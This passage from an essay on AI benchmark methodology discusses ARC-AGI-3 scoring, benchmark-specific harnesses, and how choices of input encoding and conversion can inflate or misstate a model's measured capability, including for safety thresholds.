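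A score can triple without the model solving three times as many levels. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score for a completed level depends on the square of the ratio between the number of actions a person needs and the number the model used. Using 41% fewer actions on a level the model could already finish would therefore nearly triple the score for that level. The model also completed new levels, including all six in a game where no leading model had got past the first in the official test.

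A few months earlier, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had tried to explain scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces and described three weaknesses, one of which was that a model could beat a level without learning the game. The harness may have caused some of this for GPT-5.5, since a model can't easily build on insights that have been deleted. OpenAI doesn't report a new run for GPT-5.5, so we don't know how much the harness contributed.

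ARC Prize used a plain set-up because it wants to know how models cope with a task that nobody has prepared them for, and a harness built for the benchmark partly measures the skill of the people who built it. In an early trial, researchers built harnesses with three of the public games in mind. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of TR87, a game that wasn't among the three, but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to new games, but this one apparently did carry over to one new game and not to another.

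ARC Prize also took the 97.1% as clear evidence that neither frame perception nor interface format was limiting the models. That is a reasonable conclusion for TR87, at least if the harness didn't change how the frames were presented. But the result leaves the question open for BP35, where the model failed both with and without the harness.

A common set-up also makes models from different companies easier to compare. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give every test-taker, human or machine, the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. The encodings can still differ, since people play on a coloured screen. But a common set-up can favour a company whose models need fewer special settings.

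The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, responding to OpenAI's result, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He conceded that this could make comparisons between companies less equal.

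ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its standard harness is for comparing models under the same minimal conditions, and a second harness uses the memory features that each company designed for its own models. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the second. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came from the second kind of harness.

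### When a conversion does the task

Chollet's rule allows general-purpose settings and excludes custom ones, but most conversions of grids and tables are custom to some degree. Four questions help show whether a conversion mainly makes an input easier to read or solves part of the task.

If an evaluator picks the best encoding for each puzzle after seeing the results, instead of using the same encoding for every puzzle, luck will inflate the model's score. A model with an independent 30% chance of solving each puzzle in each of five encodings would appear to solve about 83% of the puzzles (1 − 0.7⁵).

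*Does it work on each input in isolation?* If it doesn't, a description may contain the rule.

One test of a description is whether it was written without access to the answer. A description fails if it was chosen because it scored best, or if its writer had already solved the puzzle.

*Is the converted task still hard for a simple program?* If a few lines of code can solve the converted items but not the originals, the conversion has removed most of the difficulty. The comparison with the originals matters because some tasks are easy for a program from the start. For example, a program can match brackets easily whether they are written as symbols or spelled out by name.

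The table applies these questions to the counting program for one-row block shifts and to the lists of objects that Xu and colleagues made with the search program ARGA.

| Question | Run counts | ARGA's object lists |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every item? | Yes | No, the way of dividing the grid varied by task |
| Each input in isolation? | Yes | No, the choice depended on the whole task |
| Made without the answer? | Yes | Doubtful, since ARGA chose the division that worked best for solving the task |
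| Still hard for a simple program? | No | No, ARGA could solve all 50 of the easy tasks |

Run counting passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, as a simple program can demonstrate. The program subtracts a demonstration's input from its output, number by number, and adds the difference to the test input. In the opening section's puzzle, the counts (2, 3, 3) become (3, 3, 2), a difference of (+1, 0, −1). The test row 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 has counts (1, 4, 3), so the program outputs (2, 4, 2), which is correct. When run on the digits themselves, the same program outputs 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0, which is wrong because the block has a hole in it.

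Only the fourth question reveals whether a converter happens to suit the puzzles in the test. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing the converter before looking at the rules, or by testing it on several kinds of rule. The presentations of ARC-AGI-3 frames that Banwait compared would need the same check, since some included a calculation of which places a player could reach.

A conversion that fails these tests can still be useful. A company may want to know what a criminal could do with a model. The criminal may use a counting program, choose a different format for each problem and keep whatever works, so the result is meaningless only if the conversion leaks the answer, which a real attacker wouldn't have. If the question is what the model itself can work out, all four tests matter. In that case, it helps to also give the converted items to a weaker model or a simple program and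 report how much of the score they can reach without the model under test.

### Reporting the best, the average or the deployed encoding

The geometry results show how far apart the possible figures can be for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What the evaluator reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Vectors, if a product supplies only vectors | 46% |
| Average of the three notations | 53% |
| Best single notation (Euclidean) | 60% |
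| Problems solved in at least one notation | 66% |
| Best result with convert-then-solve | 96% |

The best result is the relevant one for a claim that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for models that score at least 70% on a test. This model's average score and its score in the best single notation would both be below 70%, but its convert-then-solve score would be well above it. Averaging is particularly unsuitable because adding encodings that the model reads badly lowers the average without making the model less capable.

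The 66% figure is harder to use because a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts was right, so the figure includes some lucky answers. It is a reasonable estimate of the success rate for an attacker who can check each answer, but too high for one who can't tell which of the three to trust.

The best score also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched. A reader learns little from "the highest score was 60%" without knowing whether the evaluator tested two encodings or forty, whether anyone tried having the model convert its own input, and how long the search took. The evaluator should also retest the winning encoding on new items, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise for prompts.

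The average score is still the better figure for comparing models in general, but a company testing its own product is better off using the score for the encoding its software sends. If the software sends vectors, the scores in the other rows suggest that the company should change it to send a different encoding.

In a safety assessment, the deployed encoding counts as a limit on what a model can do only if users can't get around it. A program that accepts only completed forms may never give the model a problem in the encoding it handles best. But a chat model receives whatever its users type, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can convert the input however they like.
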